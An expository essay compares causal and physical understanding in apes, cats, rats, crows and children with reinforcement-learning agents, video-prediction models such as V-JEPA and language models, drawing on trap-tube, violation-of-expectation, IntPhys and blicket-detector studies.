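An ape might also just dislike a cup that stands next to a hole. To check, Martin-Ordas and Call dragged both cups over covered holes and then uncovered one hole. The apes saw the same final scene as before, but the open hole no longer indicated where the food was. They did not choose the cup beside the covered hole significantly more often than chance (p = 0.09).

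This is better evidence of causal understanding than any result from the upside-down tube. The correct choice depends on an event that did not happen, and the apes often made it before they could have learned it from reward in that test. But all the apes had taken part in earlier tool experiments, most of them with traps, and had often seen food disappear down a hole.

An ape that understands holes in general should do well with every kind of trap. Martin-Ordas and Call compared apes' scores on four trap problems. Apes that did well with cups also tended to do well at the table with rakes (a correlation of 0.49 among 24 apes). They also report a link between the table and the tube, but that correlation (0.42 among 17 apes) has a two-sided p-value of about 0.09. The other four pairs of problems showed almost no relationship. The apes' knowledge may have been tied to particular arrangements,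 or differences in how they had to move the food may have hidden what they knew.

Povinelli and Henley (2020) think no test of this kind can succeed. They argue that researchers assume a new problem is similar enough to earlier ones for the animal to make sense of it, yet different enough that the animal can't solve it without higher-order reasoning, and that there is no principled way to strike this balance. The objection is strong against a single transfer test, because someone can nearly always name a visible feature that the old and new problems share. But if it rules out every test, Povinelli's own claim about animals and hidden causes is no longer easy to refute.

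### A trap tube for computer programs

Wenke and colleagues built a simple computer version of the trap tube to test reinforcement learning. The program controls a figure on a 12 by 12 grid and receives the whole grid as input, shown as coloured cells. Food sits in an enclosure with walls on two sides, a trap on the third and an exit on the fourth. The figure can't cross any of the four sides, but the food can pass through the exit. The figure has to fetch a stick, use it to push the food out and reach the food, all within 50 steps. The program receives a reward of 1 if the figure reaches the food and nothing otherwise.

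The trap in this task is only another barrier. A push in the wrong direction wastes time but does not lose the food, so mistakes have much milder consequences than in the animals' version.

A program that acts at random will hardly ever reach the food, and until it does, it has no reward to learn from. Wenke and colleagues therefore trained some programs with a standard method and others with an added "curiosity" reward for reaching situations that the program predicted badly. They trained each type five times on one fixed layout, for about 256,000 attempts per run. The standard programs never solved it, while the programs with the curiosity reward solved it in all five runs, after an average of 102,000 attempts.

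Wenke and colleagues then moved and resized the parts, recoloured them, or swapped the stick with another part of the apparatus. The programs failed every changed version except when the random changes happened to reproduce the original. Since the original layout never varied, a program could have solved it by memorising a sequence of moves.

In a second experiment, the programs trained on mixtures of all three changes for about twice as many attempts. The table gives the average share of test problems they solved:

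| What changed | Standard program | With curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0% | 2% |
| Colours | 0% | 0% |
| Stick swapped with another part | 35.5% | 40.2% |
| Layout and colours | 0% | 0% |
| Layout and stick | 7% | 29.7% |
| Colours and stick | 19.4% | 33.1% |
| All three | 4.4% | 24.4% |

The curious programs did far better when both the layout and the stick changed than when only the layout did, probably because swapping the stick with a wall of the enclosure made the problem easier. After the swap, the figure can pull the stick aside and walk straight to the food, as in an example that Wenke and colleagues illustrate. Solving the problem this way requires no tool use in the usual sense, and the programs solved almost nothing without a swap.

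Wenke and colleagues call the test with changed colours "structural", a term they take from Seed's work on animals, although Seed treats colour as an arbitrary property. The score of zero on this test also needs careful interpretation, because random colours can make the trap and the exit look equally plausible, and the program may have to push the food to find out which is which. A chimpanzee can see the hole through a clear tube. The changed layout is a fairer comparison because every part kept its usual colour. Even the curious programs solved only 2 per cent of the problems in that test.

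Wenke and colleagues expected the same programs to master these tasks with enough computing power, so the scores apply to small programs with limited training in 2019. They are of little use for judging newer systems, some of which have faced tool problems in the Animal-AI virtual arena. The grid world also lacks the most useful test for comparison with the rooks, which would present two traps, only one of which keeps the food, and rearrange the visible cues after training.

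## Expecting what will happen: cats, apes and AI models that watch video

An ape that loses its food in a trap may understand traps but be too occupied with handling its stick to use that understanding. Violation-of-expectation tests avoid this problem because the animal only has to watch. It sees closely matched events, some of which follow the laws of physics while others appear to break them. If it looks longer at the events that appear to break them, the experimenter infers that it expected something else.

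The method comes from research on babies, who can't answer questions or pull strings. Looking time is the usual measure, but what a baby does afterwards can be more informative. As *Quantifying 'surprise' in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus apella)* notes, infants tend to drop an object that floated when it should have fallen, and to bang one that seemed to pass through a wall. They seem to be investigating the particular thing that went wrong, which Povinelli and Penn say chimpanzees never do. A long look is much harder to interpret, because it could mean that the animal was surprised, that it likes movement, or that it found that event the more interesting of the two.

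### A box that rattles

In *There's no ball without noise*, Takagi and colleagues (2016) tested 30 cats. Most of the cats lived in Japanese cat cafés, according to Goldman in *Cats' Cunning Extends beyond the Hunt*. An experimenter shook a box, which either rattled or stayed silent, then turned it over, and an object either fell out or didn't.

Why Evolution Is True's *Do cats understand the laws of physics?* (2016) describes the box most fully. The box always held three metal balls and an electromagnet. When the magnet was on, the balls stuck to it and made no noise. The experimenter could switch the magnet on or off before opening the bottom of the box, so a rattling box could drop nothing and a silent one could drop balls. The owner held the cat while the box was shaken for five seconds and then hung upside down for five more. Scorers who did not know which version they were watching counted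 the video frames in which the cat looked at the box.

The cats looked longer at a rattling box than a silent one while the experimenter shook it, as anyone would expect. The looking times after the box was turned over are the real test:

| Shaking | Turning over | Fits the laws of physics? | How long the cats looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rattle | Balls fall | Yes | In between |
| Rattle | Nothing falls | No | In between, no different from the row above |
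| Silence | Balls fall | No | Longest |
| Silence | Nothing falls | Yes | Shortest |

The best evidence for an expectation comes from comparing conditions with the same ending. When a ball fell from the box, cats looked longer if the box had been silent than if it had rattled, and when nothing fell, they looked longer if it had rattled. Cats that simply liked rattles would have looked longer after a rattle in both cases, and cats that simply liked falling balls would have looked equally long whether or not they had heard a rattle.

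The study's weak point is that the cats looked at both rattling boxes for about the same time, though only one broke the rule. Why Evolution Is True counts this against the study's conclusion, but concedes that balls falling from a rattling box might fascinate a cat anyway. That fascination could hide the surprise. Suppose falling balls add one unit of looking time and a broken expectation adds another. The four rows then total 1, 1, 2 and 0, the same order as the cats' looking times.

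Another explanation would also produce this order. A commenter under the article suggests that a silent box that drops nothing is dull, a rattling box is moderately interesting whatever comes out of it, and something coming out of a silent box is very interesting because it was hiding. A cat could then behave this way without predicting anything, as long as it stayed interested for a few seconds after a noise and became more interested when a dull box did something.

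The cats may well have expected the balls, but a learned association would be enough to explain that. Many cats have heard a container rattle just before biscuits came out of it. Takagi and colleagues credit their cats with a "causal-logical understanding" of sounds, and also suggest a rudimentary understanding of gravity. The claim about gravity goes well beyond the results. The same commenter proposes letting the objects come out sideways. If cats reacted in the same way, their reaction would not depend on understanding gravity.

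Takagi hopes to find out whether cats can tell the size or number of objects from the noise they make. Such an experiment would also test expectation better, because leftover interest in the rattle would be about the same for both boxes. Both could rattle and drop something, and the only mismatch would be that one sounded as if it held one large ball but dropped several small ones.

The study's use of sound at least suits cats. *Cats seem to grasp the laws of physics* (2016), a release from the journal's publisher, gives Takagi's explanation that hunting cats often wait where they can't see much and have to locate prey by ear. Great apes have failed similar tests with sound, according to Plus (2019), perhaps because a noise more often means danger than food to a primate. Cats do badly on tests with strings, so a ranking of cats and apes would depend on the test used.

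### Finding things that have moved out of sight

A cat that expects a ball in a closed box must in some sense know that the ball is there. Piaget called this knowledge object permanence, and psychologists usually test it by hiding something and letting the animal search. Cats easily find food that they have just watched someone put behind a screen. In a harder version, called invisible displacement, the experimenter puts the food in a container, carries the container behind a screen, leaves the food there and shows the animal the empty container. To find the food, the animal has to infer where it was taken out.

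Cats usually fail this test. Goulet and colleagues (1994), in *Object permanence and working-memory in cats (Felis-catus)*, found that the cats searched at or near the container. *The development of object permanence in the cat* (1971) reports that kittens progress as far in their first 24 weeks as children do in their first year, but never learn to follow an object through a series of invisible moves.

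Some of these failures may be due to memory. Vitale Shreve and Udell describe a 2006 experiment in which Fiset and Doré hid an object while cats watched, then made the cats wait before searching. The cats' success fell quickly as the wait increased to ten seconds, and after a minute they did only slightly better than chance. A cat that has to watch a container move for several seconds could lose track of the food even if it understands what it sees.

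In 1992, Dumas got a much better result with a set-up that resembled hunting. The cat saw a piece of food through a transparent part of a screen, and the experimenter jiggled the food on a transparent string to get the cat's attention. As the cat walked towards the food, an opaque part of the screen blocked its view, and at that moment the experimenter pulled the food behind another screen. The cat had to anticipate where the food would be, as it would with a mouse. The 19 cats were right in an average of 8.57 out of ten trials.

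That is far above what earlier studies would suggest, but critics point out that Dumas did not rule out learning during the test. If there are two places to look, a cat that guesses on its first two trials and has learned the right answer by the third will average nine out of ten, slightly better than Dumas's cats did. The average over ten trials therefore can't show that the cats inferred anything, though their results on the first trial could.

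Another study found that cats could follow hidden food but not a hidden toy. Forman, Rowe and Leavens (2025), in *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy*, note a problem with this study too. The food or toy was always under the last cover the experimenter had handled, so a cat could find it by going wherever the experimenter's hand had last been.

### Eighteen cats in Brighton

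Forman and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by letting the cats watch. They visited 18 cats at home in Brighton and hid each cat's preferred toy in one of two cardboard boxes. A folder blocked the cat's view while the owner or the researcher either swapped the boxes or only shook them. The toy then came out of the box on the side where it had gone in or the box on the other side. A cat that had kept track of the toy should be surprised if it came out of the wrong box.

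The cats showed more interest in the expected event than in the surprising one. They approached or touched the box that the toy came out of in 24 of 36 expected trials and 11 of 36 surprising ones, and they were also more likely to play with the toy when it appeared where it should. The researchers had expected the cats to show more interest in the surprising event, as babies and dogs do.

The cats apparently noticed the difference, but this is hard to interpret as evidence for object permanence. If more interest counts as surprise, and less interest also counts as telling the events apart, the test can hardly fail unless it finds no difference at all. *Not So Curious After All* (Harris, 2025), the university's own summary, reports that cats prefer predictability. They might, but the boxes stood only two centimetres apart, and Forman and colleagues accept that the cats may have treated them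 as one hiding place. The toy was also in the right-hand box more often in surprising trials (28 of 36) than in expected ones (16 of 36). Forman and colleagues considered side as a factor in their statistical models, but with 18 cats and many other factors, such models can correct for the imbalance only to a limited extent.

The simplest trials may be the most useful part of the study. The toy went into a box in full view, a task that cats in earlier studies had no trouble with. These cats found it in only 16 of 36 trials, but in 15 trials they didn't search. In the 21 trials where they did, they found the toy 16 times and looked in the correct box first 15 times. If the trials were independent, guessing would produce at least 15 correct first choices about 4 per cent of the time. The low overall score therefore mostly reflects how often the cats searched.

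The choice of measure matters in other expectation tests with cats. *Socio-spatial cognition in cats* describes experiments in which a sound seemed to jump from one loudspeaker to another, and people rated how surprised each cat looked. In one experiment, how quickly the cats looked at the second loudspeaker did not differ between conditions. But the cats that people rated as more surprised took longer to look back at it.

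### Chimpanzees, support and a video model

Looking tests are useful for studying apes, which often do badly when they have to choose between boards with gaps. A chimpanzee that stares at an object resting on nothing has noticed that the support is missing, even if it cannot use that fact to choose a board. Cacchione and Krist studied chimpanzees' expectations about support in 2004. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues cite this work in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) as evidence that other animals also have a basic grasp of the physical world, and then look for the same grasp in a computer program.

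The program is V-JEPA, made by Meta. It learns from ordinary videos by predicting parts that the training procedure has hidden. Its encoder turns video into lists of numbers that summarise what is there, and another part predicts the numbers for the missing piece rather than every pixel. The training includes no labels for which videos are realistic and no practice on the test.

A program has no eyes to stare with, so researchers use its prediction error instead:

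1. V-JEPA receives the first part of a video and predicts the summary numbers for what comes next.
2. The encoder computes the summary numbers for what actually comes next.
3. The average difference between the two lists is the "surprise".
4. The researchers repeat this along both videos of a pair, one possible and one impossible. V-JEPA is right if the impossible one has the higher score.

Suppose V-JEPA predicts 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. If the possible video gives 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, the average error is about 0.07. If the impossible video gives 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, the average error is 0.5, and V-JEPA gets the pair right because the impossible video has the larger error. Random guessing gets half of the pairs right on average. "Surprise" is only a name for this error, and the procedure doesn't require the error to come from physics.

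V-JEPA was right on 98 per cent of pairs in IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes in which, for example, an object vanishes behind a screen. It scored 66 per cent on another set, GRASP, and 62 per cent on a third, InfLevel. Untrained programs with the same structure were close to chance on average. So were Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Garrido and colleagues asked to say which video was impossible. A version of V-JEPA trained on only 128 hours of video still beat chance.

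The results varied widely between kinds of event. A smaller version of V-JEPA scored 98.1 per cent on support in GRASP, but untrained programs scored 58.4 per cent, so part of the answer must have been visible without any knowledge of physics. Training made no significant difference on collisions or solidity. Garrido and colleagues also chose the length of video before each prediction that gave V-JEPA its best score, so their figures are an upper limit.

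The V-JEPA researchers concluded that a learner doesn't need built-in knowledge of objects to acquire intuitive physics, the everyday sense of how objects behave. V-JEPA did at least as well as people on the IntPhys benchmark.

### A flaw in the videos

Some of that success may have come from a defect in IntPhys. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) noticed that the impossible videos in IntPhys had been made by joining the start of one computer-generated clip to the end of another. Each clip had its own faint speckle, a difference of one or two shades of grey out of 255, so the speckle changed at the join. A program can detect this change, though a person would never see it.

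Villar-Corrales and colleagues wrote a detector that looks only for this change in the background. It has no notion of an object, and it got 99.8 per cent of the pairs right. They then repaired the videos so that the speckle ran smoothly across the join, and tested several programs again:

| Program | Original IntPhys | Repaired IntPhys |
|---|---|---|
| Speckle detector | 99.8% | – |
| V-JEPA 2, large | 70.3% | 58.4% |
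| V-JEPA 2, huge | 87.3% | 69.4% |
| V-JEPA 2, giant | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 92.4% | 64.6% |
| Their own program, AVJ-WM | 99.4% | 70.8% |

The detector is like the black disc in the rooks' trap tube, which let a bird succeed without considering the trap. Scores on the repaired videos are still well above chance, so the programs pick up something besides the speckle. Villar-Corrales and colleagues give no repaired score for the original V-JEPA, so it is unknown how much of its 98 per cent score would remain. The flaw doesn't affect GRASP or InfLevel, where V-JEPA's scores were modest.

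### IntPhys 2

By 2025, Meta's researchers considered IntPhys too easy and had built a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). It uses realistic scenes, often with a moving camera, in which something briefly goes out of view. Each scene comes as four videos. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is possible only without the obstacle, and changing course is possible only with it. A program that always finds the same ending more surprising will therefore be right exactly half the time.

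People watched one video at a time and rated how plausible it was. The majority verdict of three raters was right 96.4 per cent of the time. The best program in 2025, V-JEPA 2, scored only 57.5 per cent, even though Bordes and colleagues reported each program's best run. When Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 again in November 2026, every version scored within the range expected from random guessing.

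Models that answer questions in words have since done much better:

| Who or what | IntPhys 2 score | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | – |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 2025 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 2025 |
| Gemini-4 Argon | 74.6% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | November 2026 |
| People | 96.4% | 2025 |

Villar-Corrales and colleagues quote the two newest scores from a dashboard run by the Center for AI Safety. These models judge each video by itself, which is harder than comparing two, as V-JEPA does, so their scores are more impressive than they look beside V-JEPA's. On this test, language models now do better than programs built to predict video, although in 2025 it was reasonable to say that the video programs had the better grasp of physics and that language models had almost none.

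A program that scores low on a prediction-error test may still contain relevant information. Researchers can train a simple classifier to sort the videos into possible and impossible using the program's internal numbers. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that such classifiers reached roughly 55 to 68 per cent on IntPhys 2 with a range of video models, including some built to generate videos. That is higher than most of the prediction-error scores, but the classifiers were trained on the answers, unlike the people and V-JEPA.

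### When the possible event has the larger error

IntPhys 2 cancels out a liking for one ending, but doesn't show where the error comes from. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, set up a very simple case to find out. A ball falls towards either a solid platform or an opening. It then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. They made 256 variations of the scene and measured V-JEPA 2's error for each ending:

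| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, larger error | Impossible, smaller error |
| Opening | Impossible, larger error | Possible, smaller error |

V-JEPA 2 had a larger average error when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, whether or not there was anything for it to land on. Perhaps it had learned that falling things keep falling, a decent rule about motion that ignores platforms. An experimenter would have concluded that the model knew balls need support after testing only the opening, but that it expected balls to fall through platforms after testing only the platform.

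This design resembles that of the rattling box experiment, where cats also saw two endings after each of two beginnings. The cats' looking times have a similar weakness, since falling balls seem to hold their attention whatever came before. But what the cats had heard changed their response to both endings in the right direction.

Hristov and colleagues also tried flagging a video as impossible whenever its error passed a fixed score. This wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball landed on the platform. In another experiment, they took clips from a different set of simulated videos and replaced each with a single repeated frame. The average error went up, even though a still picture should be very easy to predict. Changing the colours throughout a clip made the average error go down. Some of this may be due to the scoring method, which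 lets the program process the whole clip before it predicts the hidden part.

If the error reflects physics, it should be largest where and when the physics goes wrong. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, tested this by comparing the error over the whole picture with the error in only the patches that showed the impossible event. For a small V-JEPA trained on recordings from cameras worn by babies and toddlers, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. In 19 of those, the model was right over the whole picture but wrong in the patches showing the event, so its correct answer came from elsewhere in the picture.

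That disagreement is unusually large for V-JEPA. It comes from an early stage of training, when the program was right on fewer than half of the pairs by either measure. By the end of training the measures agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs, but they had agreed on about as many before training began, so agreement alone isn't a sign of understanding. The more worrying case is a similar program trained on another set of children's recordings. Its score for continuity (objects moving without gaps in their path) was about 80 per cent over the whole picture but only 54 per cent in the marked patches.

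### Asking models what they heard

The closest test to Takagi's box for AI models is IntPhys-X, which Villar-Corrales and colleagues introduced in the same paper as the repaired videos. The model gets either one sound and two silent videos or one silent video and two sounds, and has to choose which of the two matches. For example, one video might match the sound of two drum strikes and the other the sound of three. As with the rattling box, the task requires both the picture and the sound.

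Gemini-4 Argon did fairly well on real recordings, matching sounds to materials correctly 79 per cent of the time, compared with 93.5 per cent for people. On computer-made pairs that differed only in the material, it scored 58.5 per cent, while people scored 96.6. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suspect that such models rely on what they have learned about how familiar objects usually sound, rather than on the evidence in each case. If so, they resemble a cat that has learned about biscuit boxes from experience.

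Poor perception accounts for some of the gap. Several of the models receive only a few frames per second, and people also do worse at low frame rates. When people watched at two frames per second, their score for matching sounds to movements in time fell from 95 to 72 per cent.

One of the harder tasks is a version of invisible displacement. The model first watches a clip that pairs each movement of some cups with a sound. It then hears a series of sounds, from which it has to work out how the cups have moved and pick the picture that shows where the ball is now. People got this right 84.4 per cent of the time. No model did better than chance, and Gemini-4 Argon scored 50.8 per cent. The order of the moves matters, so the model has to track the ball through each one. In an easier task, characters moved about on a grid and the model could answer by counting the sounds. Gemini-4 Argon scored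 60.9 per cent on this task, and 75.7 per cent when the prompt hinted that counting was enough.

The cats that failed to find invisibly moved food may have had the same difficulty, or they may have forgotten or not cared. Forgetting is less likely to explain the failure of a model that has the whole clip in its input, and a lack of interest can't explain it.

### Predicting an event without being able to bring it about

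A cat may expect a ball to fall out of a rattling box and still choose at random between two strings. One possible reason is experience. Most cats have heard things rattle and then appear, but few have had to work out which of two strings is tied to food. Choosing also requires more than watching. A cat that watches only has to notice that an event was odd, while a cat that chooses has to imagine pulling each string, compare the results and want one of them enough to act. Cats in Brighton often lacked that motivation.

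The same gap appears in AVJ-WM, a program by Villar-Corrales and colleagues whose workings researchers can examine. It had the best score on the repaired IntPhys videos. To test whether its predictions could guide action, the team had it navigate simulated houses. The program predicts the results of many possible routes, scores each result by how close it seems to the goal, and takes the route with the best score. It reached more than 90 per cent of goals that were about two seconds away, but only 1.7 per cent of goals in other rooms, 5 to 10 metres away.

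The main problem was AVJ-WM's scoring, not its method of searching for routes. With perfect scores and the same search, success on those goals rose to 46.5 per cent. The program could often predict what the next moment would look like, but could not identify which of its predicted futures led towards the goal.

Better prediction didn't reliably help with planning, either. As training went on, AVJ-WM's score on the repaired videos rose from 67 to 71 per cent, but its success rate in planning routes to goals two to six seconds away fell from 79.1 to 75.8 per cent. A program trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator, which chose its moves without predicting their results, reached about a quarter of the goals in other rooms. It resembled Thorndike's cats, which got out of the box without any sign of knowing how the door worked.

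## Learning a cause by watching and then acting on it

A barometer's needle usually falls before a storm, so someone watching it can predict bad weather. Pushing the needle down won't cause a storm, because the needle and the storm both depend on air pressure, and pushing changes only the needle.

Suppose storms come on 10 days out of 100, and the needle falls before nine of them but also on nine of the 90 calm days. When the needle falls by itself, the chance of a storm is 9 in 18, or 50 per cent. When someone pushes it down, the chance is still 10 per cent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the two cases differently:

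P(storm | needle low) = 50%

P(storm | do(needle low)) = 10%

The first line describes an observation, and the second describes an intervention, in which someone sets the needle regardless of the weather. A learner that has only associations, which reflect how well one event predicts another, can make two opposite mistakes. It may push the needle and expect a storm, or it may fail to produce an effect that it easily could.

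*Of babies and birds* (Taylor, Cheke and colleagues, 2014) describes a box that gives out food whenever a block lies on top of it. An animal that has seen this happen can learn to expect food when the block is there. But it has never moved the block itself, so it has no rewarded action to repeat under the law of effect. An animal that infers that the block releases the food could put the block on the box at its first attempt.

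### Rats that made their own tone

In *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, Blaisdell, Sawa and colleagues (2006) tested whether rats make the first mistake. According to the paper's *Supporting Online Material*, 32 rats experienced three kinds of event over six days of training: a light followed by a tone, the same light followed by sugar water, and a burst of noise together with sugar water. The tone and the sugar water never occurred together. For some rats a clicking sound replaced the light, and for some the tone and the noise swapped roles.

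A rat that combines the first two events could treat the light as the common cause of the tone and the sugar water, just as air pressure is the common cause of a low barometer reading and a storm. If the rat later hears the tone alone, it should infer that the light has probably been on and check for sugar water.

The researchers then put a lever in each box. When certain rats pressed theirs, the tone played for ten seconds in their own box and in a neighbour's. The neighbour heard the same tones at the same moments but had no control over them. Other pairs did the same with the noise. The researchers counted how often each rat poked its nose into the place where the sugar water arrived. A rat that reasons about causes should behave like this:

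| | Tone (shares a cause with sugar water) | Noise (came with sugar water) |
|---|---|---|
| Rat only hears it | Checks for sugar water | Checks for sugar water |
| Rat produces it with the lever | Checks less | Checks as much as before |

The rats did behave this way. A simple association predicts no difference in the left-hand column, because the tone is equally familiar whether or not the rat produces it. Blaisdell and colleagues concluded that associative theories of the time could not explain the result. But the evidence was fairly thin. The analysis left out nine rats, and the test of whether the lever mattered more for the tone than for the noise was right at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05).

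In a second experiment, some rats learned the events in a different order, with the tone before the light and the light before the sugar water. If the tone causes the light, it shouldn't matter who produces the tone. Shortly after the tone, these rats checked equally often whether they had pressed the lever or only heard the tone, while rats with the original training checked less if they had pressed the lever. But the rats trained in the new order checked relatively little even when they only heard the tone, so pressing the lever had less room to reduce their checking. While the tone was still playing, the order of training made no reliable difference to how pressing the lever affected checking.

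### A rat that is busy with the lever

A rat may also check for food less because it is occupied with the lever. Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, repeated both experiments and found that lever pressing and checking followed opposite patterns during the important sounds. They attribute the original result to this competition between responses.

Blaisdell and colleagues had anticipated the objection. In their first experiment, rats that produced the noise by pressing a lever checked for food as often as rats that heard it without pressing. The rats also pressed the lever about equally often whether or not it produced the tone. A programming error lost the lever records for the later experiments, so nobody can compare rates of lever pressing in those.

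*Re-assessing causal accounts of learnt behavior in rats* (Burgess, Dwyer and Honey, 2012) describes three further experiments that seem more damaging to the idea that rats reason about causes. In the first, pressing a new lever made rats check for food less, whichever order of events they had learned. In the second, rats first learned that the lever could produce the sound, and pressing it then made no difference to their checking. A rat that reasons about causes should do the reverse, because knowing that the lever can produce the sound gives it more reason to stop expecting food. In the third, rats with the original training responded more to the sound when it followed a signal that had predicted it, which is also the opposite of what causal reasoning predicts.

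A third explanation is based on how hungry rats behave. In *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, Bowers and Timberlake (2018) point out that a lever is about the size of prey, and that rats often grab or bite it as part of feeding. A rat that sets off the tone by doing this is at a peak of feeding motivation, while its neighbour may be doing anything when the tone sounds. Bowers and Timberlake repeated the main test with 20 rats, recording their movements continuously, and again found that rats checked for food less after a tone they had set off themselves. They report that the detailed behaviour fits neither mental discounting nor simple competition between responses.

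The effect is real, but it doesn't establish that rats distinguish observing from intervening. A short delay between the press and the tone would help by giving the rat time to leave the lever.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* replaces the lever with written problems in which two causes can produce one effect, and compares more than 20 language models with people. Learning that one cause was present should make the other seem less likely, which psychologists call explaining away. As Bowers and Timberlake put it, someone who has just pressed their own doorbell shouldn't take the chime as a sign of a visitor. People tend to adjust too little, but most of the models did not share that bias. The models seemed to follow rules more strictly, while people seemed to allow for causes that the problem hadn't mentioned.

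### Crows and two-year-olds

Taylor and colleagues built a real version of their block problem for New Caledonian crows. Inside a clear box, a piece of meat lay on a platform that tipped when a plastic block fell onto it. The box had six holes, and a dropped block would land on the platform through only one of them.

Five wild-caught crows alternated between two kinds of trial. In observation trials, the block sat on a ledge inside the box, just below the useful hole, with a second piece of meat wired to it. When a crow pulled at this meat, the block fell off the ledge, the platform tipped and both pieces of meat came out. In experimental trials, the block lay on the ground outside with no meat attached, and the crow had to pick it up and drop it through the useful hole.

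The crows got the meat in every observation trial and soon learned to push the block directly. In the experimental trials, none of the five put the block into the box, although each had 100 attempts. Three other crows learned to do it after an average of 112 trials when the researchers rewarded them step by step, so crows are capable of the movement.

The team gave 22 two-year-olds the same box with marbles instead of meat, and 16 solved it. One did so before seeing the block fall. The others needed about six trials on average, roughly half of them observation trials. (The team left out 15 more children, mostly because the apparatus jammed or the child reached into the holes. Even if all 15 would have failed, 16 of 37 would have succeeded.)

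Of 14 successful children whose videos the team studied closely, nine tried only the correct hole. If the children had chosen among the six holes at random, nine or more would have done this in about one in 11,000 experiments. They may have understood that the block had to hit the platform. But they may instead have been putting the block back where it had been, because it had always started on the ledge just below that hole. Moving the ledge away from the correct hole would distinguish between these explanations.

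The children also had more help. They began by dropping a marble into a toy marble run, which is good practice for dropping a block into a box, and the crows had no such warm-up. An adult also kept encouraging the children to get the ball. The crows' 100 failures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all five birds touched the block during their first ten experimental trials and none touched it during their last ten. By then they had learned that these trials brought no food, so we can't infer much from the later failures about what they had understood.

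In an earlier experiment by Auguste von Bayern and colleagues, crows that had pushed a platform down with their beaks later dropped stones on it when it was out of reach. Taylor and colleagues suggest that crows can use a cause they have felt through their own bodies but perhaps not one they have only seen. This fits the graded view of causal understanding, in which a species may learn about causes from some sources but not others.

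A reply, *Corvids create novel causal interventions after all*, argues that the conclusion was premature on methodological and theoretical grounds, and that Taylor's team had analysed earlier research ambiguously. Taylor's team had itself called for larger samples and other tasks. In National Geographic's *Intelligent crows flunk causality test but babies pass*, Taylor speculates that learning causes through observation alone helped to make humans so successful, though a sample of five crows is little evidence for that idea.

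### Any blicket or all of them

A blicket detector is a box that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in 2000 to study how children learn causes. Nobody can identify a blicket by its appearance. The box's mechanism is also hidden, so the learner can find out which changes turn on the light but not how the box works.

Researchers usually use one of two rules. Under the "any" rule, a single blicket lights the box. Under the "all" rule, the blickets must be on it together. With three objects, A, B and C, of which A and B are blickets, the rules produce these results:

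| Objects on the box | "Any" rule | "All" rule |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | On | Off |
| C alone | Off | Off |
| A and B | On | On |
| A and C, or B and C | On | Off |
| All three | On | On |

Testing A and B together therefore can't distinguish the rules, however often the learner repeats the test. Testing one object at a time identifies every blicket under the "any" rule, but under the "all" rule the box stays dark every time, so the learner has to think of testing pairs.

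In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) let 85 children aged four and five explore a detector on a screen. On average, they lit it within half a minute but kept exploring for several minutes. Children who had first seen clear examples of both rules tried about 5.4 of the seven possible combinations, and the others tried about 3.8. The children identified blickets better than chance, though far from perfectly.

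The children also repeated many tests, which is understandable because they did not know that the machine would always give the same result. They often changed the order of the objects, perhaps because they thought order might matter.

Another version of the test shows whether a learner can apply a rule to new objects. The learner first sees evidence for the "all" rule, and then sees the same box with three new objects. A does nothing alone, but A and C together light the box. Nobody tests C alone. Under the "all" rule, both A and C must be blickets, while under the "any" rule, only C is. Earlier experiments found that four-year-olds tend to call A a blicket, while adults often fall back on the "any" rule.

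### Language models as experimenters

Early language models did badly on blicket tasks. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) reports that Google's LaMDA largely failed to follow the evidence, and suggests that this kind of learning may require exploring the world for oneself. A review in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes similar failures by GPT-3 and PaLM, and by reinforcement learning programs that could handle only the causal arrangements from their training.

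GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the detector into a text game so that models could choose their own tests. With eight objects that may or may not be blickets and two possible rules, there are 2⁸ × 2 = 512 possible explanations. A good test eliminates about half of those that remain, whatever the result. A simple program that always picked the most informative move found the answer every time under both rules.

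GPT-4o, which often repeated itself when it had to choose which lockbox part to move, did much worse. By the end of its tests, it had narrowed the 512 explanations to an average of one or two under the "any" rule, but to only about 40 under the "all" rule. Random moves left about 30 and 64, respectively. The "all" rule is therefore harder to work out through random moves, but GPT-4o's advantage over random moves was also much smaller under that rule.

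The models also made mistakes when they didn't have to choose the tests themselves. GX-Chen and colleagues gave several models the results of the informative program's tests, which contained everything needed to find the answer. The models improved under the "all" rule, but only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score. In one trial, GPT-4o wrongly stated that one blicket had lit the box by itself, and so concluded that the other was not a blicket. Most models also resembled adults more than four-year-olds in the test with new objects, perhaps because they had learned from text that adults wrote.

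The gap between the rules disappeared when researchers asked a model to list many possible explanations, treat them as equally likely and choose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. The models could evidently use the "all" rule once they considered it seriously. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses blickets to study a related habit, confirmation bias, which here means choosing tests that fit one's current guess. A model alternates between guessing and testing for 45 turns, and the researchers compare how many tests fit the guess with how many go against it.

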